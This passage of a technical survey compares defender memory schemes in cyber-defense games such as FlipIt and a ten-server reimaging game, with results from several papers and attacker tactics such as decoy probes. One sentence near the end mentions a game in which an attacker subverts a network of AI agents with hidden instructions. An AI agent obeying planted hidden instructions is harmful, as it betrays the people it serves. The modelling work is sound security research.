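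sum over i and j of q(i, j) × P(i, j) − the cost of its moves per unit of time,

where P(i, j) is the probability that the defender's last moves on the two resources were more than i and j steps ago, so that the attacker still holds both. The defender's strategy is fixed, so every P(i, j) is a known number and the whole expression is linear in the variables. The constraints make the clocks behave like clocks:

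- The variables are at least 0 and add up to 1.
- If the attacker takes nothing, both clocks advance by one, so for i and j above 0, q(i, j) equals the probability of having been at (i − 1, j − 1) and taken nothing.
- If it takes one resource, that clock returns to 0 and the other advances. If it takes both, both return to 0.
- When a clock reaches the limit T, the attacker must take that resource.

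Dividing each variable by q(i, j) turns the solution into a strategy, the probability of each action at each pair of readings.

In one example the defender moves at random times, on average once per unit of time on resource 1 and three times on resource 2. The program's solution for the attacker has no randomness. It is a repeating cycle of 20 steps in which the attacker takes resource 2 near the middle and both resources at the end. Laszka and colleagues also solve the program for many rates of defender moves, to find the rates that are best for the defender when the attacker always replies optimally. The defender's benefit jumps as the rates rise, because at some point the attacker stops attacking.

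With T = 30 and two resources, the paper's count is 900 variables, one for each pair of clock readings. With four actions per pair, the number is nearer 3,600. If a step is a month, T = 30 covers two and a half years of key changes. But the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of resources. Counting actions, ten resources would need about 6 × 10^17 variables.

The program finds a best reply to a fixed opponent. To look for an equilibrium, Laszka and colleagues started with a random defender and optimised the two players in turn. In the vast majority of cases the strategies oscillated, which they took as a sign that no equilibrium exists. But strategies can oscillate even when there is an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, players who take turns switching to their best reply cycle forever, yet the game has an equilibrium in which each picks at random. In FlipThem with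 capped clocks, each player's benefit is linear in its own probabilities, so a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The alternating search can miss it because each player replies only to the opponent's latest strategy.

The same kind of program would work for one server in the server game. With caps, a server has at most 28,611 summaries and the defender has two actions, so the program would have about 57,000 variables. The defender would have to know how likely each summary is to follow from the one before, which depends on the attacker. For ten servers, there are 4 × 10^44 joint summaries, and the program is too large to solve.

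### Training a network on the summary

Eghtesad and colleagues instead use deep Q-learning to let the defender learn from simulated games. A neural network replaces the table of estimates that Oakley and Oprea used for FlipIt. Each estimate is the total future payoff the defender can expect if it sees a given summary, takes a given action and then plays as well as it can.

The network takes the numbers for all ten servers and outputs eleven estimates, one for reimaging each server and one for doing nothing. The earlier version of the work uses fifty inputs and one hidden layer of 64 units. The published version merges each server's status with its time until return and uses two hidden layers of 32 units. With fifty inputs, a network of that shape would have 3,051 adjustable weights, which replace the 4 × 10^44 entries of a table.

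Training runs for 500 simulated games of 1,000 steps. In each step the defender either takes the action with the highest estimate or, to explore, a random one. At first every action is random. The share of random actions falls steadily to 2% over the first 100,000 steps and stays there. The simulator then returns the payoff and the next summary, and the program stores the step in a memory of the latest 5,000, the equivalent of five games. It picks 32 stored steps at random and nudges the weights so that the estimate for the action taken moves closer to a target:

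target = payoff in this step + 0.99 × the highest estimate for the next summary.

For example, if the defender holds all ten servers, does nothing and estimates the value of the next summary at 88, the target is 0.982 + 0.99 × 88 = 88.1. The payoff would reveal a takeover, but it is used only to compute the target, so the finished policy doesn't need it.

The discount factor of 0.99 gives weight to benefits that arrive long after an action. If the hand-worked rule discounts future control instead of stopping after 20 steps, the defender reimages when its belief exceeds 1 − γ^7, where γ is the discount factor. This cut-off is 0.52 for γ = 0.9 and 0.07 for γ = 0.99. A defender using the 0.52 cut-off would wait far too long. The 0.07 cut-off is too low, but only because the formula ignores later takeovers, which do occur in the whole games used to train a network.

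Eghtesad and colleagues warn that a high discount factor makes training slower and less stable. The server game also requires very precise estimates, because reimaging a healthy server while holding the other nine lowers the defender's payoff by about 0.08, but the estimates it has to compare are around 90. An error of a tenth of a percent can therefore reverse a decision.

### Training both players

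A defender trained this way has learned a reply to one fixed opponent, and a new attacker may beat it. Eghtesad and colleagues therefore put the training inside a loop called the double oracle:

1. Give each player a set of strategies, at first the hand-written rules.
2. Estimate the payoffs for every pair of strategies, and find an equilibrium of the small game in which the players may use only these.
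3. Train a new attacker against the defender's equilibrium mix and add it to the attacker's set.
4. Find the equilibrium again, train a new defender against the attacker's mix and add it to the defender's set.
5. Repeat until neither newly trained policy earns more than the current equilibrium does.

The old strategies stay in the sets, so a policy that beats only the latest opponent doesn't displace the rest. With exact best replies and finitely many strategies, the loop is guaranteed to end in an equilibrium of the full game. Deep Q-learning finds only approximate replies, so that guarantee no longer holds. When the loop stops, the network has found no better reply using this summary, but a player with a longer memory might still have one.

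Training against a mix also makes the summary less adequate. A mix assigns a probability to each attacker strategy, so in a given game the defender faces one attacker without knowing which. Probes from before a reimage can help the defender tell a fast attacker from a slow one, but the summary omits them. The summary's three numbers can therefore be sufficient against each attacker in the mix but not against the mix as a whole.

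*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a defender in FlipIt loses by not knowing its opponent. The game lasts 100 steps, and its one resource earns its holder 1 per step. A move costs 2, and checking who holds the resource costs 1. The network receives the last known owner and two capped clocks, with a separate input for each possible reading and one for "unknown". This avoids picking a number for an event that has not happened yet.

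Defenders that each trained against one of five hand-written attackers earned 40.0 on average against that attacker. A defender trained on a changing mix of all five earned 31.1 in its best version, one trained on the five in sequence earned 23.2, and the best hand-written defender earned 13.8. The mixed training also did better against unseen variants of the attackers, averaging 32.3 compared with 14.2 for training in sequence.

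### What the trained defenders earn

In the server game, the loop settled after each player had been trained about four times, which took roughly six hours of computing. Over eight runs with the baseline settings, equilibrium payoffs averaged 47.81 for the attacker and 88.92 for the defender, with standard deviations of 1.77 and 1.04. In the runs that the revised version lists separately, the attacker earned between 46 and 49 and the defender between 87 and 89. If neither player acts, the attacker earns 26.89 and the defender 98.20.

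A game that is not zero-sum can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the loop finds only one. To check whether the starting point mattered, Eghtesad and colleagues also started the loop with two players who never act. The attacker then earned 46 to 51 and the defender 89 to 90, close to the earlier results.

The cost of a probe affects the attacker's payoff much more than the defender's. When a probe costs 0.05 instead of 0.20, the attacker's equilibrium payoff rises to about 63, while the defender's falls only to between 86 and 87. If the attacker gains only from servers it controls, and not from offline ones, a cost of 0.20 stops it from probing at all, and both players earn what they would if neither acted.

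The table shows the defender payoffs that Eghtesad and colleagues report for four of the hand-written rules and for the learned equilibrium mix.

| Attacker | Never reimages | Uniform | MaxProbe | Probe-Count-or-Period | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never probes | 98.20 | 95.83 | 98.20 | 98.20 | 97.47 |
| Works on the most-probed server | 47.69 | 67.12 | 86.82 | 93.01 | 87.84 |
| Picks servers at random | 46.74 | 76.23 | 75.21 | 89.48 | 88.16 |
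| Stops at half the servers | 85.98 | 81.32 | 80.09 | 88.81 | 87.91 |
| Learned | 72.29 | 87.10 | 91.32 | 91.32 | 92.38 |

The learned defender does far better than most of the rules, but Probe-Count-or-Period beats it against all four hand-written attackers. The learned defender does better than Probe-Count-or-Period only against the learned attacker, by 1.06, which is about the spread between runs. Probe-Count-or-Period and the attacker that stops at half the servers are still an equilibrium of the full table, since neither would gain by switching to another strategy in it. Eghtesad and colleagues write that the learned pair is optimal for both players. In their results, the attacker could gain 0.68 by switching from its learned mix to a hand-written rule, though that is within the noise.

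The argument for the learned defender is that it is harder to exploit. The first trained attacker faced Probe-Count-or-Period alone and averaged 0.672, or 67 on the table's scale, while the best hand-written attacker earns 46.38 against that rule. (In the earlier version, an attacker trained against the rule learned to probe servers it already held.) The table doesn't show the rule's weakness because its learned attacker is a mix that the loop shaped mostly against later defenders. By the end of the loop, the attacker's payoff had fallen back to about 48.

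The learned defender also wastes some reimages. Against an attacker that never probes, every server is certainly clean, yet the defender's payoff drops by 0.73. This corresponds to about 0.6 servers offline on average, or a reimage every 11 or 12 steps. Long games without a single probe are probably rare in training, so training does little to correct this error.

### What the clocks add

The earlier version's abstract presents the compact memory as a way to improve training significantly. But neither version reports a defender trained without the two clocks, so the results don't show how much the clocks contribute. The earlier version compares several variants of deep Q-learning, but all of them receive the same summary.

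Comparing two hand-written rules offers a partial substitute. MaxProbe and Probe-Count-or-Period both use the probe count, but only the second uses the probe clock. Against the attacker that picks servers at random, MaxProbe scores 75.21 and Probe-Count-or-Period scores 89.48. But MaxProbe also reimages every four steps, even without a good reason to, so the gap cannot be attributed to the clock alone.

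One can calculate the contribution exactly for a single server facing attacker A if the defender sees every probe. Each line gives the best rule that uses only the listed information.

| What the defender uses | Best rule | Share of time in control |
|---|---|---|
| Probe count | reimage at the first probe | 58.8% |
| Probe count, with random timing | reimage with a probability that rises with the count | 69.7% |
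| Time since the reimage | reimage after 31 steps online | 71.8% |
| Time since the last probe | reimage after 11 silent steps | 71.8% |
| Probe count and time since the last probe | wait 23, 14, 9, 5, 3 or 1 steps, by count | 73.7% |
| Direct sight of takeovers | reimage at once | 89% |

A fixed rule that uses only the count does badly because A stops probing after a takeover. The count then stays the same, so a defender that waits for a second probe eventually loses the server permanently. Adding the probe clock solves this problem, but a plain timer that ignores probes comes within two points of the best rule. The count and the probe clock are a sufficient summary against A, so extra memory could not raise the result above 73.7%. The remaining gap to 89% exists because the defender cannot see takeovers.

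The clocks may help more in the ten-server game, because an attacker can concentrate its probes on one server and a plain timer doesn't account for that. Training the same network with neither clock, each clock alone, and both, against the same mix of attackers, would test this. The defender's payoff varies by about one point between runs, so eight runs of each version could reliably detect only differences of a point or more.

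Researchers have run similar tests on other security problems. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, a 2024 paper on defending a simulated network, adds pieces of information to the defender's observations one at a time and reports the payoff after each addition. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) trains simulated attackers with and without several kinds of memory and finds that memory helps greatly.

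The survey *SoK* (2026) covers 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. It finds that 20 of them clearly treat a partly hidden state as if the player could see all of it, and that another 20 do so to a milder degree. Eghtesad and colleagues avoid this mistake by giving the defender a memory, but they don't measure how much it helps. Cadet and colleagues let the user set the cap on their two clocks but report no comparison of different caps.

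Eghtesad and colleagues also set the miss rate to 0 for almost all the equilibria they report, although the reimage clock matters most when the defender misses probes. In the earlier version's one test with half the probes missed, the trained defender again receives all five numbers.

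## Comparing the summary with richer forms of memory

Researchers have also built defenders that replace counts and timers with the full belief, a belief rounded to a coarse grid, a window of recent observations, or a neural network's learned memory. The table lists what each would require in the ten-server game.

| What the defender keeps | What the designer must supply | Size for ten servers | Main weakness |
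|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and clocks | a choice of numbers | 30 to 50 numbers | loses whatever the designer left out |
| Belief | the attacker's strategy, α and the miss rate | up to 3 × 10^14 probabilities | wrong if the assumed attacker is wrong |
| Window of 50 steps | a length | 1,100 inputs | drops everything older |
| Recurrent network or transformer | a lot of training | the designer's choice | hard to audit |
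| Coarse grid over beliefs | all that the belief needs, and a grid | 524,800 points | rounding errors |

The belief is this large because it covers every joint condition of the ten servers. If the attacker probes each server independently, the defender can keep ten separate beliefs, with 280 probabilities in total. The window needs 22 inputs per step, one for each possible observation and each possible action. The grid is for a defender that tracks only who holds each server and rounds every probability to 0, 0.5 or 1.

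A recurrent network keeps a fixed-length list of numbers and updates it with each new observation, using a rule learned in training. A transformer keeps the past observations themselves and learns how much weight to give each one. *SoK* recommends windows of recent observations, recurrent networks and transformers for handling a hidden state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a window as an approximation to a sufficient summary.

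In the server game, short windows handle unprobed servers badly. Attacker A, for example, stops probing after a takeover. Against it on one server, the best rule that reimages when the last N steps contain no probe uses an N of 15 or 16 and keeps the server in the defender's control 68.3% of the time. The probe clock alone gives 71.8%, because a defender using it leaves a server alone until someone has probed it. A window that reaches back to the last reimage would also show whether the server has been probed, but it needs more inputs.

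Some designers combine the number of alerts with their timing. The defender in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) receives an alert history in which old alerts fade, and it acts on the current observation alone as a practical substitute for the full history or a belief. Suppose the fading multiplies a probe count by 0.9 in each step. At step 130, the quiet server's three probes, at steps 110, 112 and 115, give a count of 0.48, the same as a single probe at step 123. Against attacker A, however, the beliefs are 0.44 for the three probes and 0.10 for the single probe. A second count that fades by 0.99 per step would distinguish the two cases, with values of 2.5 and 0.9.

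### Why one cut-off on the belief can be enough

A belief is hard to compute for many servers, but for a single server the policy that uses it can be very simple. In the memoryless game of Datar and Dujardin, the defender earns 1 for each step in which it controls the server and loses C each time it reimages the server, which restores control at once. Reimaging therefore earns 1 − C in the current step, regardless of who controlled the server before. Waiting earns 1 − b on average, where b is the defender's believed probability that the server is compromised. They prove that the defender should reimage exactly when b exceeds a fixed cut-off.

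A plot of each action's value against the belief b shows why. Reimaging leaves the server clean whatever b was, so the value of reimaging is a flat line.

The value of waiting is a curve that never bulges upwards. Suppose b is 0.3, and a tip would move it to 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. The defender can ignore the tip, so it cannot hurt, and the value at 0.3 is at most the average of the values at 0.1 and 0.5. Such a curve lies below a flat line over one unbroken range of beliefs. If reimaging is worthwhile when the server is certainly stolen, that range extends up to 1, and its lower end is the cut-off.

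This argument assumes that the attacker's behaviour depends only on who holds the server. Datar and Dujardin use a different proof, which requires that a seen probe always be stronger evidence of a compromise than silence. Against attacker A, silence can be the stronger evidence. In their version of the game, a probe after 30 silent steps lowers the belief from 0.55 to 0.05. The cut-off still holds because the flat-line argument doesn't depend on which is stronger evidence.

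Against attacker A, a cut-off on the belief is equivalent to a cut-off on the time since the last probe. If the defender sees every probe and each succeeds with probability 4.9%, reimaging at a belief of 0.3 means reimaging after 21 silent steps. If A probes five times less often, the belief takes 106 silent steps to reach 0.3. A defender that stores the belief can keep the same cut-off and change only the probing rate used to calculate the belief, although the best cut-off will also shift somewhat.

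With only one cut-off, the defender has little to learn. Datar and Dujardin replace the sharp cut-off θ with a smooth curve that gives the probability of reimaging,

1 / (1 + e^(−K(b − θ))),

where K sets the steepness. They then adjust θ by policy gradient, a method that repeatedly moves a parameter in the direction that raises the average payoff. This means training one number, whereas a network of the kind Eghtesad and colleagues use has about 3,000 weights. In their simulations, the defender's equilibrium cut-off rises as reimaging becomes more expensive.

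The theorem doesn't apply to the ten-server game, because the best cut-off there falls as probes accumulate. For a single server, though, a fixed cut-off does almost as well as a falling one. If the defender can miss probes, they are also unsure how many there have been, so two situations with the same probability of compromise may require different actions.

### A cut-off that moves with the clock

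A defender can also use a belief and a clock together. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) studies a service that runs as several copies on separate machines, so that clients still get correct answers when a few machines fail. Each machine is healthy, compromised or crashed. Its controller sees only the number of alerts from an intrusion detection system, weighted by priority, and not the attacker's actions. From these alerts it computes its belief that the machine is compromised and decides whether to recover it, which means starting a fresh copy.

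Leaving a compromised machine alone costs η per step and a recovery costs 1. The controller should recover when

b ≥ (1 − W) / η,

where W is the future cost that it saves by recovering now instead of waiting. W itself depends on the belief, so the formula does not immediately give a single cut-off. Hammar and Stadler prove that one exists under five conditions:

- Attacks, crashes and software updates all have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.
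- The probabilities of an attack and an update add up to at most 1.
- Compromised machines crash sufficiently more often than healthy ones.
- Every number of alerts is possible in every state.
- The more alerts there are, the more they favour an intrusion over normal operation.

They consider the last condition the most doubtful. If it fails, a cut-off can still be nearly optimal, but nothing guarantees it.

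Many such systems also recover every machine on a schedule, in case an intrusion goes unnoticed. The cut-off, which is constant without a schedule, then rises as the next scheduled recovery approaches, because recovering early helps for less time. Suppose η is 2, an attacker compromises a healthy machine with probability 0.1 per step, and the alerts carry no information. Ignoring crashes and updates, the cut-off is 0.19 three steps before the scheduled recovery, 0.26 two steps before and 0.50 one step before. At that last step W is zero because the machine will be replaced anyway, so the formula gives 1/η.

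Hammar and Stadler describe the schedule as a maximum time between recoveries, but their constraint forces recoveries at fixed times. An early recovery doesn't change those times, so the controller needs to know the time until the next scheduled recovery. If the limit restarted after every recovery, the controller would instead need the time since the last one, like the reimage clock in the server game.

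The theorem also makes the rule much easier to compute. With a recovery every 25 steps, there are 24 cut-offs to find, and without a schedule there is only one. An exact algorithm took 744 minutes to solve the 25-step problem and had not solved the unscheduled one after 10,000 minutes. A search over cut-offs took about 15 minutes on the 25-step problem, with the same average cost as the exact algorithm, and 9 to 23 minutes on the unscheduled one. PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning method, took 29 minutes on the unscheduled problem and ended with an average cost of 0.21, compared with 0.15 to 0.16 for the cut-off search.

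They then ran the system on 13 physical servers with ten types of intrusion and background traffic, in one-minute steps. They used 25,000 samples to estimate how many alerts to expect with and without an intrusion. The table gives averages over 20 runs that started with three machines. Availability is the share of time in which few enough machines had failed for the service to work.

| Strategy | Availability | Steps from compromise to recovery | Share of steps with a recovery |
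|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the belief | 0.99 | 1.43 | 0.09 |
| Every 15 steps | 0.97 | 6.06 | 0.065 |
| Every 15 steps, plus a new machine when alerts double | 0.95 | 5.42 | 0.05 |
| Never | 0.08 | 1,000 | 0 |

The belief controller recovers a stolen machine within about a minute and a half, but it also recovers machines more often. With recoveries every 25 steps, the simple timer's availability falls to 0.93 and its delay rises to 8.64 steps. When the system starts with nine machines, the timers reach similar availability but still take three to four times as long to recover a stolen machine.

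The belief controller ran without a schedule in these tests, so its results don't depend on the interval the timers use. The tests compare only a constant cut-off with a timer, so the moving cut-off remains a theoretical result. The full system can also add machines, which may explain part of its higher availability but not its faster recoveries.

The probe clock would not work well with alerts like these. In the alert model that Hammar and Stadler use for their calculations, a healthy machine produces at least one alert in 65% of steps and a compromised one in 93%, so the time since the last alert would usually be close to zero in both cases. The number of alerts is much more informative, and a belief can combine many of these weak signals. But the belief is only as accurate as the alert model, and an attacker can provoke needless recoveries with false alerts. Hammar and Stadler leave that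 attack to a game-theoretic version of the problem, which Hammar includes in his thesis.

### Grouping beliefs and looking ahead

When several machines affect one another, the exact belief soon becomes too large to compute. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with approximations at three points.

A particle filter represents the belief by a collection of sample states, or particles. For the quiet server, the defender might start with 1,000 particles after the third probe, 139 of them compromised and 861 healthy. A silent step is consistent with all the compromised particles but only nine tenths of the healthy ones, which leaves 139 and 775. Drawing 1,000 new particles from these in proportion gives about 152 compromised ones, which matches the exact belief of 0.152. More particles make the estimate more precise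 but the computation slower.

The defender then groups similar states, for example by recording only whether any machine in each network zone is compromised, and rounds the probabilities of the grouped states to a grid such as 0, 0.5 and 1. With eight machines and no zones, there are 256 states and 32,896 grid points, few enough to compute the best action at each. The resulting error is at most ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest difference in optimal cost between two beliefs that share a grid point.

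Rounding can reduce the defender's control only slightly. A defender that rounds its belief about one server to 0, 0.5 or 1 can place its cut-off only at 0.25 or 0.75. Against attacker A, a cut-off of 0.25 keeps the server in the defender's control 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the best possible rule. A cut-off of 0.75 does so only 65% of the time.

Finally, the defender uses a method called rollout to improve on the grid policy while it is running. Before each decision, the defender simulates each possible action followed by some steps of the grid policy, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. If the simulated costs are exact, the resulting policy is never worse than the grid policy. The simulations use the current model of the system, so when the system changes, the defender can update the model without recomputing the grid policy.

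Hammar and colleagues tested this on eight machines, with 30-second steps and an alert model based on 24,386 measured steps. In a second scenario, new background processes changed the alert pattern after step 200.

| Method | Preparation | Time per decision | Cost, stable system | Cost, changed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover every five steps | none | 0.01 s | 168.09 | 168.09 |
| Grid policy alone | 17 min | 0.01 s | 106.00 | 114.48 |
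| PPO | 80 min | 0.01 s | 19.71 | 49.71 |
| Grid policy with the longest rollout | 17 min | 19.31 s | 20.12 | 20.92 |

On the stable system, PPO matches the rollout on average but varies more, with a standard deviation of 9.32 against 0.45. After the system changes, the rollout adapts in 19 seconds, while PPO needs more than 30 minutes of retraining. But the rollout can adapt only after someone has measured the new alert pattern and updated the model. The longest rollout also takes almost two thirds of each 30-second step, which would be too slow for a system that has to react within a second.

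A further test used CAGE-2, a simulated network on which researchers have tested more than 35 methods. It has 145 possible actions and over 10^47 states, which were grouped into 427,500 states covering the attacker's position, its target and the decoys in place. The grid was as coarse as possible, so the grid policy acted as if the most likely grouped state were certain. Its cost was 15.19, which rollout lowered to between 13.23 and 13.32. That is similar to the results of the best earlier methods, a tree search (12.98 at best) and Cardiff, a deep learning method. When the decoys stopped working partway through, the cost was 37.89 for rollout, 38.71 for the tree search and 57.45 for Cardiff.

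On the same benchmark, they gave four learning methods either the latest observation or the particle filter's belief.

| Learning method | Cost with the latest observation | Cost with the belief |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 280 | 119 |
| PPG, a variant of PPO | 338 | 299 |
| DQN, a form of deep Q-learning | 479 | 462 |
| Cardiff | 13.69 | 13.31 |

The belief lowers the cost every time, but only PPO improves by more than the standard deviations, which run from 58 to 267 for the first three methods. The learning method matters far more than the type of memory. Cardiff with only the latest observation does nearly nine times better than PPO with a belief.

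Their results on grouping also support hand-made features. They compared the zones, defined by a person, with groups taken from a trained neural network. The two did about equally well with few machines, but the zones led to much lower costs as the number of machines grew.

### Memory that a network learns

A designer who has no model of the attacker can let a neural network learn what to remember. Simon and colleagues compared ways to do this for simulated attackers, which also face hidden information. Each attacker had to gain full control of two sensitive machines in a computer network of five to eight. The simulator generated a new computer network for every game, and each observation contained only the result of the latest action. An attacker that scanned a machine for its operating system would see the answer once and have to remember it.

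All five versions used PPO. One had no memory, and the others added a window of 4 to 32 observations, an LSTM recurrent network, a transformer, or a running record. The running record is a table of everything the attacker has found out so far, and the program updates each cell by keeping the larger of its old and new values. Each version had 250 tuning trials, followed by five training runs.

| Memory | Training steps until the policy settled | What the attacker learned to do |
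|---|---|---|
| Running record | 1 million | scan first, then choose a matching exploit |
| Transformer | 2 million | try every exploit in turn, without scanning |
| Window | 4 million | match some exploits to earlier findings, and try the rest in turn |
| LSTM | 4 million | scan, but take almost twice as many steps |
| None | 4 million | finish the task, but with many more steps |

The attacker with the running record also earned the highest rewards at every network size. The attackers with a record, a window or a transformer all finished in about 15 to 20 steps, so the difference in reward came mainly from wasted exploits, which carried three times the penalty of scans. Simon and colleagues attribute less than 15% of the variation in the LSTM's and the transformer's results to architectural settings such as memory length, so tuning these further probably would not have closed the gap.

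The record works well because the facts about a machine don't change during a game, so the attacker never has to discard one. Simon and colleagues warn that hand-made records could become hard to maintain in networks where machines shut down or firewall rules change. The ten-server game has this problem because a reimage makes the probe count out of date, so the defender has to reset it.

The record also loses negative results. A scan that finds no web server on a machine leaves a zero in the table, just as if the attacker had never scanned for one. For the defender in the server game, the absence of an event is often the most useful evidence. This kind of record would show that someone had probed the quiet server, but not that fifteen steps had since passed without a probe, which the probe clock does track.

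In *CyberWorld* (2026), the defender learns a recurrent memory that serves as an approximate belief about the whole computer network. During training, the neural network that holds this memory must reconstruct what the defender sees, including machine data, the network graph and text logs. This encourages it to retain details that affect the payoff much later. The defender then learns its policy in games that the neural network simulates.

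### When to use which

None of these experiments includes a defender with a probe count and a probe clock. The timers that Hammar and Stadler used as baselines, for example, trigger recovery without using alerts. So no one has measured how much of the belief's advantage over a timer a good hand-made summary would capture.

*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) illustrates how much the value of a richer memory depends on the task. Its agents use noisy signals to search for beacons. On one task, a hand-written rule that uses only the latest observation and moves towards the nearest signal finds all five beacons in each of 300 test games, so a richer memory could hardly help. On two other tasks the same rule does badly, because it ignores how likely each possible location is and how uncertain the estimate is.

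| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Little training data | Counts and clocks | With a hand-made record, the simulated attackers learned in a quarter to half the steps that learned memories needed |
| Known, simple attack pattern on independent servers | Counts and clocks | They determine the belief, so a richer memory adds nothing |
| Someone must be able to audit the rule | Counts and clocks | An auditor can check "two probes, then 14 silent steps" against a log by hand |
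| Many kinds of alerts, with frequent false alarms | Belief, or learned memory if no alert model exists | False alarms keep resetting a clock, while a belief weighs each alert by how informative it is |
| Many machines that affect one another | Belief from a particle filter, over grouped states | With two servers and one attacker, the same counts and clocks can go with a belief of 0.84 or 0.24 |
| A good model that someone keeps up to date | Belief with rollout | The defender can adapt in seconds, without retraining |

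## Testing the policy against an attacker who learns it

Most of the single-server calculations so far hold the attacker's strategy fixed and optimize the defender's. But an attacker can study the defender and learn when it reimages the server. Because the attacker decides when to probe, it can also control what the defender's probe clock reads.

### Resetting the clock with decoys

A defender that relies on the time since the last probe expects probes to stop once a server is stolen. The attacker can hide the theft with a decoy, which is a probe on a server it already holds. Wellman and Prakash wrote a decoy attacker by hand, but it appears in none of the equilibria they found. Their strongest defender reimages at the first probe, which leaves no quiet period to disguise. In 2019 Eghtesad and colleagues trained an attacker against the Probe-Count-or-Period rule, which reimages a server after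 too many probes or too long a silence. The attacker learned to send decoys on its own.

An attacker that values control can quickly make up for the reward it loses by using a decoy, provided it holds few servers. Holding a third server raises its reward from 0.500 to 0.622 per step, a gain of 0.122. A decoy that saves that server reduces the reward by 0.20, which the attacker recovers within two steps. The tenth server adds only 0.011 per step, so recovering the same amount takes 18 steps. Each decoy also uses the attacker's one action for that step, so an attacker that refreshes five stolen servers every ten steps has only half its actions left for new attacks.

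Attacker A probes a server with probability 0.1 per step until it takes control. Suppose it then sends decoy probes while it holds the server. If the defender tracks only the time since the last probe and reimages after 11 silent steps, one decoy every ten steps lets A keep control forever and lowers A's payoff by 0.02 per step. This defender controlled the server 71.8% of the time against the original A, but with decoys its share falls towards zero as the game gets longer.

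A defender that also counts probes loses much less, with its share falling from 73.7% to 68.4%. Its best rule against A waits 23 silent steps after one probe but only 3 after five, so each decoy shortens the next wait. If A takes the server with its first probe, four decoys let it hold the server for 50 steps instead of 23. If A needs five probes to take the server, a decoy gains it nothing.

Two simpler defenders now do better. One uses only the probe count and reimages at random moments, more often as the count rises. It stays at 69.7% because a decoy only brings the next reimage closer. The other is a timer that reimages after 31 steps online. It stays at 71.8% because it doesn't use probes.

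The count limit in Probe-Count-or-Period restricts decoys in the same way. With a limit of seven, an attacker takes the server within six probes 65% of the time, and can then send about two decoys on average before the seventh probe triggers a reimage.

An attacker that gains as much from an offline server as from a stolen one can also exploit the defender's response to silence. It probes a healthy server once and then leaves it alone. When the quiet period ends, the defender reimages the server, which takes it offline. The attacker gains more from this downtime than it loses by making the single probe.

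### Striking right after a reset

A defender that ignores probes and resets on a fixed schedule has a different weakness. In FlipIt, where each player learns of the other's last move only by moving, an attacker that learns the time of one reset knows the times of all later ones. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the attacker's best reply is to move immediately after each reset, if the interval between resets is longer than the cost of the attacker's move. Suppose the defender resets every 50 steps at a cost of 5 and the attacker's moves cost 10. The attacker then controls the resource almost all the time and earns 1 − 10/50 = 0.80 per step, while the defender loses 0.10 per step.

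A periodic defender can still win by resetting so often that the attacker cannot gain enough in any interval to cover the cost of an attack. With these costs, the defender has to reset slightly more often than once every 10 steps. The attacker then gives up, and the defender earns just under 1 − 5/10 = 0.50 per step.

The defender can instead make the waiting times random. Van Dijk and colleagues tested exponential waits, which make the last reset useless for predicting the next one, and delayed exponential waits, which begin with a fixed time. The table shows the defender's benefit per step at each schedule's best settings, against an attacker that learns the time of the last reset whenever it moves. The periodic column comes from their formula for driving the attacker out.

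| Attacker's move cost ÷ defender's | Periodic | Exponential | Delayed exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The plain exponential schedule beats a periodic one only if the attacker's move cost is low compared with the defender's. When it is higher, both schedules drive the attacker out at the same average reset rate, so the defender gets the same payoff from either.

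The delayed version is better in every row. At a cost ratio of 2, the best settings are a fixed wait of 12 steps plus a random wait that averages about 6. The defender resets only about every 18 steps, but the attacker still stays out because it can't find out whether a reset has happened without making a costly move.

Randomizing the time between moves makes the defender do worse if the attacker isn't adapting. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, among renewal strategies with the same average rate, the periodic one is best against an attacker that gets no feedback. For example, suppose the attacker moves every 50 steps and the defender moves at the same average rate, with unrelated timing. The defender controls the resource half the time if it moves periodically, and 37% of the time if the intervals between its moves are exponentially distributed.

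The same is true of a single server facing attacker A. A fixed timer of 31 steps gives the defender control 71.8% of the time, and the best memoryless timer gives about 62%. A timer that waits 20 steps and then a random time averaging 10 steps gives about 70%, only about 2 percentage points less than the fixed timer.

How much this randomness helps depends on what the attacker can see. In the server game, the attacker notices when it loses a server it held, so it can attack again without knowing any schedule. *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) makes the same assumption in an extension of FlipIt in which attacks take a random time to succeed. It shows that if an attack is more likely to succeed early than late, the attacker should always start a new one immediately after losing control.

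A known schedule still helps the attacker decide when to stop. A fourth probe succeeds with probability 18.1%, so if success gains the attacker 0.122 per step, the probe's expected gain reaches 0.20 only if the next reset is at least about nine steps away. An attacker that knows the schedule can skip probes that would come too late, but it can't identify them under a memoryless timer.

In other games the attacker cannot see resets. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a network of AI agents that an attacker subverts with hidden instructions. The defender can reset agents, and the attacker must probe to find out which ones it still controls. Random timing should help the defender more in such games, as it does in FlipIt.

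### When half the probes go unseen

When Eghtesad and colleagues set the miss rate to 0.5, Probe-Count-or-Period did badly. In the equilibrium among the hand-written strategies, the defender played Uniform and the attacker played MaxProbe, which targets the server it has probed most. The attacker earned 0.883 and the defender 0.533.

These numbers are hard to compare with the baseline results. This attacker probes at every step while the defender holds any server, and the payoff curve never exceeds 0.982, so at 0.20 per probe it could earn at most about 0.78. The test probably used a lower probe cost or otherwise different settings. The choice of Uniform is still informative because Uniform ignores probes, so missing them cannot hurt it. It became the best defender because the others got worse.

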